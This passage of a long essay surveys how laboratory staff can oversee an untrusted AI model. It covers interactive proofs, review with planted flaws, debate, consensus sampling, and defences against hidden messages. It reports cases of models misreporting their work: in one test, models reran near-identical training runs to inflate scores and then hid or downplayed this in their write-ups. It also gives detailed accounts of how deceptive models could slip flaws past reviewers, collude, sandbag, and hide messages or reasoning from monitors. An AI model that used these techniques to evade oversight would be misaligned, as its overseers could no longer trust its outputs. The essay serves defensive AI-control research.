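So on each new input $x$, the human wants to know whether most survivors agree with $f(x)$. Nobody could check them one by one, but the AI can count them and prove the result. During testing, it states the number of survivors and proves it with an interactive proof of the kind described above. Without this proof, the AI could understate the total and pass off a small group of survivors as a majority. When $x$ arrives, the AI must use a method of Goldwasser and Michael Sipser to show that a large share of survivors agree with $f(x)$. The human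 picks a random scrambling rule that assigns a code to every program, picks a random target code, and asks for a survivor that agrees with $f(x)$ and has that code. Such a survivor probably exists if many survivors agree and probably doesn't if few do. The AI can't invent one, because the human can test any program it offers. The human flags $x$ if the proof fails or the AI breaks the rules.

If $f$ is honest, the human flags at most about 0.3% of inputs. Since $x^*$ is random, there is about a 99.7% chance that fewer than a third of the survivors are wrong on it. In that case, if $f(x^*)$ is wrong, fewer than a third of the survivors can agree with it, because any that agree are also wrong. The AI then has only a small chance of getting through the protocol with a false claim that a majority agrees.

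The theorem depends heavily on $x^*$ being chosen at random. A real adversary would hide the fault at one of the few inputs on which the survivors disagree. The essay lists this as something to fix, along with the need to keep consulting the AI while the program is in use. Sending the AI the random choices in advance shortens each consultation to a single message, but someone still has to keep the untrusted model running. Extending the theorem to several bad inputs may be easy. The theorem also requires acceptable behaviour to have a fairly simple description. The essay calls this plausible for a standard as low as not doing anything catastrophic, even if human values as a whole are very complicated.

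An AI might also refuse to build a good $f$. The essay treats this as less of a concern, on the grounds that training selects against models that often perform poorly. But in the experiments on exploration hacking, models held back even under that kind of training.

Scale is a further obstacle. The AI has to count over every program in the family, and no physical computer could go through a list of $2^{1000}$ programs. The essay also names this as a weakness. The human's work is polynomial, but it grows in proportion to the length of the program's description. For a description of 10 billion bits, which is small for a modern language model, the experts would have to give about 7 trillion correct answers by the same calculation.

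## Judging answers that no machine can check

Many of the laboratory's questions have answers that no proof checker can verify. The staff might want a plan for testing a new antibiotic, an analysis of last month's cell-culture data, a forecast of how fast a resistant strain will spread, or advice on whether to publish a dangerous method. Someone who may be less expert in the subject than the model has to read the answer and decide whether to act on it.

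Mistakes in these answers take different amounts of time to discover. Staff can check an analysis within days by rerunning it from the raw data. They can check a forecast once they know the outcome, but they need roughly a hundred forecasts to distinguish a forecaster whose "80%" events happen 80% of the time from one whose "80%" events happen 70% of the time. They may never discover that policy advice was bad, because nobody sees what would have happened under the alternative.

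### How many flaws get through

Suppose the model produces 1,000 results, 5% of them flawed, and reviewers catch 90% of the flawed ones. They reject 45 of the 50 flawed results and pass 5. If they never reject a good result by mistake, they accept 955 results, of which about 1 in 190 is flawed. That may be tolerable if the flaws are accidental, but a deceptive model would put them where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

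The staff can measure their catch rate by planting flaws. A colleague takes results known to be sound, spoils some of them in ways that would matter, and mixes them with the rest without telling the reviewers which ones. If the reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted flaws, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 78% to 97%, so they might miss from 2 to 11 of the next 50. This estimate doesn't cover flaws more subtle than the colleague can invent.

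Resubmission undoes much of the protection. A flawed result with a 10% chance of passing review has a chance of

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. If the model may resubmit each of its 50 flawed results up to ten times, about 33 get through instead of 5. Real attempts aren't independent, but this is little comfort if the reviewers explain their rejections, because each explanation teaches the model what they notice. Staff can also do this to themselves. If they ask for ten research plans and keep the one that reads best, they are selecting for persuasiveness as well as quality.

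Rejected attempts must therefore count against the source. In the example, reviewers reject 4.5% of the results from an honest model (90% of the 5% that are flawed), but would reject 90% from a model that submitted only flawed work. Each rejection multiplies the odds that the model is the bad one by 20, and each acceptance multiplies them by about 0.1. If nine versions are rejected and the tenth passes, a reviewer who sees only the tenth has mild evidence in the model's favour, even though the full record is overwhelming evidence against it.

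That calculation overstates the evidence, because an honest model can fail nine times at the same hard question for the same reason. Nine rejections on one question are much weaker evidence than nine on separate questions, and the fair comparison is with a trusted model's record on equally hard work. The rule also won't expose a model that sabotages one result in 1,000, since its overall record looks almost the same as an honest model's. But if the staff allow two attempts per question and keep the rejected one in the file, that model's chance of getting a sabotaged result accepted is at most 19% instead of 65%.

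### When the reviewer is wrong

Rejections should count against the model only if they are right, and in some fields many no longer are. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them when it could search the web. The graders initially thought it had gotten several more wrong, but when they checked with the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. In every such case, the corrected solution agreed with the model's.

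*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) re-examined 98 rejected answers to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written test, and traced 86 of the rejections to the test, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. Thirty of another 50 expert-written questions, on condensed matter theory, also contained errors. An audit of rejected answers can't find cases where the model and the answer key made the same mistake.

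Staff who work with an untrusted model will learn to defer to it when they disagree. They will usually be right to defer, but a deceptive model could exploit this habit when it eventually gives a false answer. Staff should therefore settle each disagreement with a check that neither they nor the model controls, such as a simulation, a separate derivation or an experiment, and record who was right. This is easier for physics problems, which end in a number that people can recompute, than for research plans.

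Adding reviewers helps less when they tend to miss the same flaws. If three reviewers each catch 90% of flaws, together they miss 1 in 1,000 when their errors are independent, but 1 in 10 when they all miss the same ones. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), which tests models on 82 unsolved problems in mathematics and physics, warns that its evaluators may share errors and that their agreement is not a measure of how often they wrongly accept or reject an answer. Copies of one trusted model are especially likely to make the same errors.

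### Checking the records behind a write-up

People have recently reviewed AI models' work on AI research in this way. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method that would match a recent human one they had never seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for speed, and Fable 5 achieved none of it.

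The two models' write-ups gave a different impression. When the models stopped making progress, they reran almost identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will beat the average by about 1.5 points even when the method does nothing. This is another form of resubmission, but the reviewer doesn't see the rejected attempts. The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both models also presented borrowed ideas as new. Owen and Bye couldn't tell how far this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, and concluded that a person would have to check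 all of the models' research carefully.

The write-ups were misleading mainly because of what they left out, so a reviewer could have confirmed most of their sentences and still reached the wrong conclusion. Reviewers should therefore check the records. The laboratory's own machines should log every run in a place the model can't edit, and the staff should repeat the final experiment themselves with new random numbers. The model's transcripts are also worth reading, but they may reveal less if the model predicts that people will read them.

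Reviewers can also choose questions they know more about than the model does. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* calls this a *shadow evaluation*. Agents work on a research question that people have already answered but whose answer they haven't published, and those people judge the result. In two such trials, the agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers firmly rejected both papers, for reasons such as poor judgement about what is worth publishing and failure to back out of dead ends. Newer models haven't removed the need for review. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of those models, nor any of four others, did Epoch AI's real tasks to the standard it expects of its employees.

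Two papers are a small sample, and nothing suggests that the agents in these trials were holding back. But the laboratory can mix shadow questions in with its real ones, as it can with the unpublished problems it uses for training. It could then see how good the model's research is when someone competent can judge it, and whether its ordinary reviewers reach the same verdicts as the people who know the answer.

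### Breaking an answer into steps

Help from an unreliable model can still make a reviewer more accurate. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer hard questions while chatting with a model that often made mistakes. These people did substantially better than the model alone, and better than people working without it. The model's errors were unintentional, though, and a deceptive model could mislead the same people.

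An answer is safer to use if it comes in pieces small enough to check. Someone who can't judge a forty-page analysis may still be able to judge whether one table matches the raw data. The model breaks its conclusion into claims, and those into smaller claims, until a person can judge each one. If each round splits every claim in half, an argument of 1,024 steps is reduced to single steps in ten rounds.

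Checking every step takes a lot of work and produces false alarms. If a reviewer wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, then 55% of sound forty-step arguments will draw at least one objection ($1 - 0.98^{40}$). Somebody also has to check that the steps together support the conclusion. An analysis of a drug trial can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, because it leaves out the patients who dropped out.

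### Training for answers that people can check

Training a model only to be right may make its answers hard to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained this way on grade-school mathematics. The model ended up writing largely unintelligible solutions that still reached the correct answer, and contractors with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

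They tried to fix this with a game between a large *prover*, which writes solutions, and a small *verifier*, which scores how convincing the solutions are. Each round has two stages.

1. The developers train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions by the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They train the prover in two roles, which its prompt announces. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns one for solutions that are *incorrect* and convince the verifier.

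Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became easier for the contractors to judge, although no person was involved in the training. By the end, the solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, and correct far more often. They were still correct less often than solutions from the model trained only to be right, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well. One with a ten-thousandth made the training unstable, and one as large as the prover didn't become more robust.

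The laboratory would have trouble using this on its hardest questions, because both stages depend on knowing which solutions are correct. In the main experiment, the helpful and sneaky provers were the same network with different prompts, so a laboratory that copied the set-up would also be training its untrusted model to write convincing errors. The sneaky solutions became subtler, and the contractors seemed to get worse at spotting them, though the study that measured this had design flaws. A trusted model could play the sneaky role instead, but then the verifier would only learn to catch errors that a weaker model can produce.

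### Debate

Another way to find the weak step in a long argument is to reward an equally capable model for finding it. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, one AI defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person judges. For example, if the first model submits a large program, the second might claim that one function fails on a certain input. The dispute might then narrow to a single line, and finally to which version of a software library the company uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

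This works only if the attacker can find the flaw, and a dishonest debater can make that impossible. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this *obfuscated-argument problem* with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, but it is actually the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the claim is false but doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which without factoring the number, which neither debater can do. He will probably lose whichever range he challenges. Arguments like this arose unplanned in earlier debate experiments.

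In *prover-estimator debate*, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each claim is.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the claim under debate is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. Alice gains if these imply that his earlier figure was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if they imply the opposite.
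4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it, with higher stakes each time.
5. When the claims are simple enough, a person judges the last one, and that judgement replaces Bob's probabilities in the scoring.

Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 0.9, but his probabilities for the subclaims imply 0.6. If Alice said "too high", she gains 0.3 on average, multiplied by the stakes for that round. Suppose instead that she offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither of them can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice has to pick one, and it is probably true, so Bob's figure is wrong by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his figure will be wrong by about 0.01, so she can't profit much from a flaw that she can't locate either.

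The price is that Bob can also reject some correct arguments by doubting many of their steps. An honest Alice is sure of winning only if her argument is *stable*. If every subclaim has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most $\rho\varepsilon$, for some small number $\rho$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. Overturning the majority would take serious flaws in a sixth of all the studies, and $\rho$ is 4. In a chain of ten steps that all have to hold, $\rho$ is 10. Alice's guaranteed expected payoff is $1/\rho^{d+1}$ after $d$ levels of splitting. With three levels that is 1/256 for the drug and 1/10,000 for the chain, which leaves very little for training to work with. The method therefore suits conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, as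 in much of medicine, better than long deductions. (The main theorem in the original version was wrong because of how it defined stability. The version of July 2026 corrects it.)

The theorem leaves three gaps for the laboratory. First, it assumes that Bob is trying to win, but two copies of an untrusted model might cooperate instead. A weak trusted model can't simply take over as Bob, because the proof lets Bob use Alice's abilities at every step of his calculation. Second, Bob's work grows with $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, a factor of 64 for two and about a billion for ten, so each claim has to split into only a few parts. Third, and most importantly, the guarantee is an average over questions, so a single well-chosen lie hardly affects the expected score.

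### How far a weaker judge can reach

All these methods have a weaker party judging a stronger one, so it matters how quickly they fail as the gap grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated this by having language models play against each other in four games. They gave each model a rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, on the Elo scale that chess players use. The overseer's chance of winning is

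$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

where $E_G$ is the overseer's rating and $E_H$ the opponent's. They then fitted lines that relate these ratings to the models' general ability, for which they used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. The table shows their estimates for an opponent 400 points above the overseer in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
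|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden malfunction in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge would be right 50% of the time by guessing. The figures also assume the best number of intermediate stages. In these stages, the overseer first checks a slightly stronger model, which then helps to check the next. Errors accumulate, so if each of four stages succeeds 90% of the time, all four succeed only 66% of the time.

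These figures are extrapolated from models of 2024 and early 2025 that were only role-playing, so the exact percentages shouldn't be given much weight. It is more useful to look at how the results of each game change with model ability. In debate, more capable judges did better but more capable debaters did not, which is a reason to use the strongest trusted model available as judge. With backdoors, ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. But stronger attackers mostly improved at writing backdoors that worked at all, and their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than those from weaker models. A laboratory should still be cautious about relying on a weaker model to review code from a much stronger one.

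### What an outside filter cannot catch

Better reviewers wouldn't solve the problem completely. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some harmful outputs will get past any efficient filter that sees only the prompt and the answer. The proof assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist, meaning puzzles that are quick to set but take a long time to solve, however many computers the solver has.

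The standard puzzle is to square a number $t$ times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by $n$, the product of two secret primes. For example, with $n = 77$, starting from 2 and squaring ten times gives the remainders 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16. Someone who knows that $77 = 7 \times 11$ can skip most of this, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by $6 \times 10 = 60$, so the answer is $2^4 = 16$. With primes hundreds of digits long and an enormous $t$, only the person who set the puzzle has a shortcut.

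A language model chooses each word partly at random. A malicious model can replace those random choices with a puzzle and an encrypted message. Both look random, so no efficient filter can tell the resulting text from a harmless model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model did. In the theorem, the text does harm once the world "solves" the puzzle, much as a business plan might do harm only after years of consequences that would take too much computation to predict. Ball and colleagues prove similar results for filters that screen prompts. When the filter is much faster than the model, these results assume time-lock puzzles. If the model shares a secret key with a malicious user, or has a public key, the standard assumptions behind encryption are enough. The results on prompt filters matter less to a laboratory that writes all its own prompts.

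Ball and colleagues concede that the models they construct are contrived, and the theorem gives no reason to think that any real model behaves this way. But they reply that attackers have exploited contrived-looking flaws before. In 2016, thieves used one to steal more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The result means that the laboratory's staff cannot prove that an outside filter catches everything harmful in free text, however much they work on it. It doesn't apply to narrow answers, because a puzzle that needs a number hundreds of digits long won't fit into a choice among 1,000 options.

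### Consensus among several models

The probabilities behind an answer may show whether it is safe even when its text can't. A language model can calculate how likely it would have been to write any given text, so the staff can check whether other models might have written the same answer. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) turns this into a procedure for $k$ models, at least $s$ of which are safe, and nobody needs to know which ones.

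1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and have it write an answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to exactly that answer.
3. Accept the answer with probability

$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}$$

4. If the answer fails, start again. After $R$ failures, give no answer.

Suppose two of three models are safe, and the three assign an answer probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10. The answer passes with a probability equal to the mean of the two lowest values divided by the mean of all three, which is 0.025/0.05, or one half. If the third model has planted something in its answer, it might assign that answer a probability of 0.5 while the other two each assign it 0.00001. That answer passes about 6 times in 100,000.

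The chance of an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. If each of the two safe models has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a certain kind of flaw, then with $R = 20$ the risk is at most 20 in a million, whatever the third model does. The risk still grows with the number of attempts, but it starts from the safe models' tiny risk rather than a reviewer's 10% miss rate. A low $R$ means more refusals. If the two safe models' distributions overlap by 0.2, where 1 means identical, the probability that the procedure gives no answer is at most $0.9^R$, which is 12% for $R = 20$.

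Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts, with two ordinary sources and one that hid a made-up credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would have returned a tampered picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none, and with $R = 4$ it always produced a picture. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%. The tampered source was also easy to catch, because it gave its own pictures a probability of 1.

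The guarantee depends on having enough safe models. If all of them learned the same flaw from the same data, the procedure will let it through. An attacker would have to plant a hidden trigger in more than $k - s$ of the models, which is hard if different developers trained them but may not be if one laboratory trained them all. The guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time, so the risk adds up over many prompts. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), a follow-up, describes a method that records acceptance probabilities after failed rounds and is meant to identify which models are unsafe to sample from on a given task. Reviewers need a similar rule for rejected work.

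Overlap is the harder problem, because two harmless models will rarely give similar probabilities to the same long text. If asked for a ten-page research plan, the procedure would almost always give no answer. It works better on short, constrained answers such as a chemical formula or a yes or no. It also discards any answer that only one model could have produced because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, "a lone 'genius' model could also be the malicious one". The laboratory can therefore use consensus sampling for routine work that its trusted models could nearly have done, but not for the original ideas that made the untrusted model worth keeping.

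## Hidden messages in the model's answers

An answer can be correct, pass every check and still contain a message that the staff can't see. Suppose the untrusted model writes two pages on why an enzyme breaks down in heat, and every sentence is true. The model still chose among equally good words, ordered its reasons and picked an example. If it made those choices according to a code, anyone who knows the code can read the hidden message.

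A hidden message might be meant for a different model that processes the text, a student model that trains on it, or a later copy of the same model. A later copy has the same weights, so it may be able to work out the code without any prior agreement. For example, a message could specify which question other copies should answer falsely.

### How much a text can carry

Any answer that can be worded in many acceptable ways leaves room for a hidden message. If a text has 100 places where two wordings work equally well, there are $2^{100}$ versions of it, and the choice among them can carry up to 100 bits, enough for 12 characters at 8 bits each. With four good wordings at each place, the limit doubles to 200 bits.

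Often one wording is more usual than the other, and a model that keeps to its usual habits can then convey less. If it normally picks one wording with probability $p$, the choice carries at most

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. For a wording that the model normally uses nine times out of ten, this comes to 0.47 bits, so 100 such choices carry 47 bits. The model could send more, but the rarer wordings would then turn up too often, and a statistical test might pick that up.

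Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured this freedom in a small chatbot, Llama-2-7B. Its answers to everyday requests averaged 1,274 characters, with room for 783 bits of hidden information. Its solutions to mathematics problems averaged 807 characters, with room for 521 bits. Both come to a little over 0.6 bits per character, so a 2,000-character page would have room for at least 1,200 bits. A laboratory that sets a limit of 1,000 bits for narrow answers would exceed it with one page of ordinary prose. These figures are the most an answer could hide, but Norelli and Bronstein (2025), in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, show that a language model can hide a great deal.

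### Messaging and hidden reasoning

A model can hide information it already has, or it can hide the reasoning it uses to work something out. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) distinguishes three behaviours.

- In *steganographic messaging*, the model puts a piece of information that it already has into text that looks innocent.
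- In *encoded reasoning*, the model works through a problem in writing that people can't follow, but makes no attempt to disguise this.
- In *steganographic reasoning*, the model works through one problem in text that appears to be about another.

Other writers use these terms differently. Roger and Greenblatt, for instance, use "encoded reasoning" for reasoning that a model hides by steganography.

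Messaging is the main danger in answers, because the model can do its thinking beforehand and only has to hide the result in the answer. Encoded and steganographic reasoning matter when staff read the model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Some plans take too many steps for a model to work out without writing anything down. If the written reasoning shows no trace of such a plan, that is evidence that there isn't one, unless the model can hide its reasoning. Staff can notice encoded reasoning and refuse any answer whose reasoning they can't follow, but steganographic reasoning gives them no warning.

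Monitoring a model's written reasoning may already be getting less useful as a safeguard. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect models to become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in the models it tests before release.

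### Which of these a model can learn

Schulz and colleagues compared how easily models learn the three behaviours when deliberately taught. They turned off the models' usual written reasoning and gave them an ordinary question along with a step-by-step calculation to do in secret, such as keeping a running total. For messaging, the prompt supplied the results of the calculation, so the model only had to hide them. The encoded reasoning task had no ordinary question. Another model rated how suspicious each disguised answer looked.

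The team tried three methods of teaching:

- **Examples in the prompt.** Eight frontier models received instructions and two worked examples. Several of them hid messages accurately without looking suspicious. Essentially none could do the same with reasoning. They got the first few steps right and then did no better than guessing.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about 100 training steps. In steganographic reasoning it had reached only 69% accuracy after 760 steps, on a task where guessing gives 50%.
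- **Supervised fine-tuning.** Six models with 30 billion to 975 billion parameters trained on finished examples of the behaviour. This is the strongest of the three methods.

The table shows how many steps of supervised fine-tuning the models needed to reach 95% accuracy on two hidden calculations. In one, the model kept a running total and recorded its remainder after division by 3. In the other, it tracked a ball under one of five moving cups.

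| Model | Total: messaging | Total: hidden reasoning | Cups: messaging | Cups: hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not within 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not within 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not within 21,000 | 1,900 | Not within 19,000 |
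| Inkling | 1,000 | Not within 2,000 | Not tried | Not tried |

Encoded reasoning never took more than 200 training steps to learn. Where the models learned steganographic reasoning, it took 2.4 to 20 times as much training as messaging. In five of the eleven combinations they didn't learn it, although the team stopped two of those runs after twice the training that messaging had needed. Schulz and colleagues suspect that steganographic reasoning is hard because the model has to do several things at once at each step: recover its last hidden result, calculate the next one, hide that too and still write a sensible answer to the visible question. They didn't test this explanation.

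The results were very different when the visible task made hiding convenient. In this version, the model tried several ways of packing a set of weighted items, and it hardly mattered which ones it tried. GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models to manage steganographic reasoning from examples alone. It got 92% of the hidden calculations right, compared with 46% when it had to answer without working. With reinforcement learning, the Qwen model reached 100% accuracy in about 20 steps. A Qwen model about ten times as large learned the behaviour even when rewarded only for a correct final answer.

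The team changed one value in the successful models' hidden working to test whether the models were using it. Beyond the first few steps, none of the models recovered the correct results. Most carried the error forward and the others lost track, which suggests they had depended on the hidden text.

These results are fairly reassuring for staff who read a model's reasoning, but not very reassuring about its answers, because every model in the fine-tuning experiments learned to send hidden messages. Even for reasoning, the reassurance is limited, because frontier models received only examples, the weakest of the three methods, and the more capable models in each experiment were the ones that succeeded. The laboratory's model is more capable than most of those tested. Real work also contains many choices as arbitrary as the packings, such as the names of variables in a program. However, the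 models were asked or trained to hide things, so the experiments don't show how likely a model is to start doing so by itself.

### The steganographic gap

The traditional way to look for hidden messages is to compare a suspect text with ordinary ones. This requires texts known to contain no hidden messages, which nobody has for an untrusted model. It also fails if the model encodes its messages so that the coded texts have exactly the same statistics as its ordinary ones.

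In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) compare how much a text helps a *receiver*, who may know the code, and a *sentinel*, a trusted reader of similar ability who doesn't. Both attempt the same task with and without the text. If the text helps the receiver more, it contains something that only the receiver can use.

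Let $Y$ be the correct answer to the task, $X$ the question and $Z$ the suspect text. Write $U(Y \mid X)$ for the best average score a reader can achieve from the question alone, and $U(Y \mid X, Z)$ for the best with the text as well. The text's value to that reader is

$$I = U(Y \mid X, Z) - U(Y \mid X)$$

and the *steganographic gap* is the difference between its values to the two readers:

$$\Delta = I_{\text{receiver}} - I_{\text{sentinel}}$$

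Suppose the task is a set of yes-or-no questions, and both readers get 50% right without the text. With it, the receiver gets 90% right and the sentinel 60%. The text raises the receiver's score by 40 points and the sentinel's by 10, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing that by the receiver's 40 gives a normalised gap of 0.75, so three quarters of the text's benefit to the receiver is unavailable to the sentinel.

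To estimate the gap, the staff would do the following:

1. Choose a task with known answers on which the suspected message would help.
2. Have the untrusted model write several texts for each question. Anwar and colleagues usually used five.
3. Put each question to the receiver and the sentinel, with and without the text. Both must answer at once, so that they can't work out the answer afresh.
4. Average the scores and subtract. If the text lowers a reader's score, count its value to that reader as zero, because the reader could have ignored it.

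In the laboratory's case, the receiver would be another copy of the untrusted model.

The measure gave sensible results in tests on models the team had trained to use codes. It was close to zero when the receiver and sentinel were the same model, and reached 0.92 when the sentinel didn't know the receiver's code words. It shrank when the sentinel had longer to think about the text. The measure depends on a message's usefulness rather than its length, so a single hidden bit can produce a large gap if it settles an important decision.

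However, a message can be present even when the gap is zero, because the gap reflects only information that helps with the chosen task. The team proved that for any finite list of tasks, some message will produce no gap on any of them. A message may also be useless until the reader learns something else, and an instruction to wait a year before acting would have no effect during the test. Finally, the receiver could sandbag by pretending that the text didn't help. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is harder than ordinary sandbagging, because the receiver would have to match the sentinel's score without knowing what it is, but the laboratory would still be relying on a model it distrusts to do its best.

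The gap can also be positive when there is no message, because a sentinel weaker than the receiver may understand less of an honest text. This is a serious problem for the laboratory, whose trusted models are usually trusted because they are weak. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing sentinels of different abilities, since a gap that persists with a very capable sentinel is stronger evidence of a hidden message. If the message is for a student that the laboratory hasn't trained yet, there may be no suitable receiver to test. The staff should therefore investigate any large gap, but the absence of one isn't enough reason to release a text.

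### Rewriting by a trusted model

The staff can try to destroy a hidden message without finding it. A trusted model paraphrases each answer, and the staff use only the paraphrase. If the message depended on the original wording, most of it is lost.

Roger and Greenblatt tested in 2023 whether rewriting a model's answers removes hidden messages, mostly using GPT-3.5 to rewrite answers from the stronger GPT-4. They built the best hiding methods they could, and rewriting nearly always reduced what got through to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Because this is an average, a complete message could still occasionally get through. By their formula, a 30-bit message that arrives intact 5% of the time and scrambled otherwise counts as only about 1.2 bits.

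The rewriting added about 5% to the price of an answer and 50% to the time it took, at 2023 prices and speeds. It barely affected the quality of mathematics solutions but lowered the score for open-ended answers by 8%. Roger and Greenblatt warn that the loss of quality could be larger if the trusted model is much weaker than the model whose answers it rewrites.

Rewriting works much less well on messages that depend on content, because a rewriter that preserves the meaning also preserves any message that is part of it. For example, a model might encode a message in the example it chooses to illustrate a general idea. The trusted model doing the rewriting may recognize that another example would work as well but lack the knowledge to supply one. In a program, it may judge that the order of two commands is probably arbitrary but be unable to tell whether it can safely swap them.

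Anwar and colleagues trained models to hide one fact about each applicant in summaries of loan applications. They used six methods, two based on layout, two on wording and two on content. A gentle rewriter completely removed the message for only one of the six. A more aggressive rewriter disrupted all four layout and wording methods, but a reader who knew the code still made the right decision 95% of the time with one content method and 100% with the other.

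The aggressive rewriter also damaged the facts in 12% to 24% of the summaries, depending on the method. In one case it turned an applicant's annual expenses into monthly ones, a twelvefold error. The laboratory should therefore check each answer after rewriting it, because a check on the original doesn't cover mistakes that the rewriter introduces.

A rewriter is better at removing messages hidden in an answer's content if it knows what to look for. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that messages carried by a model's line of reasoning survived ordinary rewriting better than messages carried by keywords. When they told the rewriter which feature of the reasoning to flatten, the share of messages that arrived intact fell by a further 58 to 72 percentage points. The laboratory usually won't know which feature that is.

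Rewriting every answer is worthwhile even if most contain no hidden message, because a detector can miss most of the messages. In tests on small open models, Dimgba and Williams (2026, *STEGOGUARD-LM*) rewrote every answer and prevented the full recovery of 103 out of 104 messages carried by wording. When they rewrote only the answers flagged by a detector set to raise few false alarms, they prevented the full recovery of just one. A more sensitive setting stopped more messages but also altered 35 of 104 answers that contained no message. Even when rewriting prevents full recovery, a reader may still recover part of a message.

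### Removing the choices

A safer approach is to give the model fewer choices. The strictest version is the fixed list of answers, which works whether a hidden message depends on wording or content. However, the staff learn only which answer the model chose.

People who need a longer answer from the model can require a *canonical form*, a rule that allows only one way to write each answer. The order of a 20-item list can carry about 61 bits of hidden information, since there are $20! \approx 2^{61}$ possible orders, and requiring alphabetical order removes this capacity. If a measurement is accurate to three digits and the model reports twelve, the other nine can hide about 30 bits, which rounding removes. The two prime factors of 8,051, smaller one first, can be written in only one way, so a correct answer can't carry a hidden message.

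A simple program can enforce many of these rules by sorting lists, rounding numbers, deleting comments from code, standardising the layout and renaming the variables. Unlike a rewriting model, such a program makes the same changes every time and doesn't need to understand the text. Roger and Greenblatt suggest similar rules for content, such as requiring the best-known example of an idea, or prime numbers from a standard software library. But the rules only cover choices that somebody thought of. Two pieces of code can do the same job by different methods, and no formatter will turn one into the other. Code without comments or meaningful names is also harder for people to review, and a rule that favours familiar examples may exclude the original ideas that the laboratory wanted.

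The staff can also discard the explanation and keep only the object they have checked, such as a chemical formula or a program. Deleting the model's reasoning unread does not reduce accuracy, but the staff lose any warning signs in it. Forbidding written reasoning altogether lowered the accuracy of Zhou and May's models by between 20 and 43 percentage points on science and mathematics tests.

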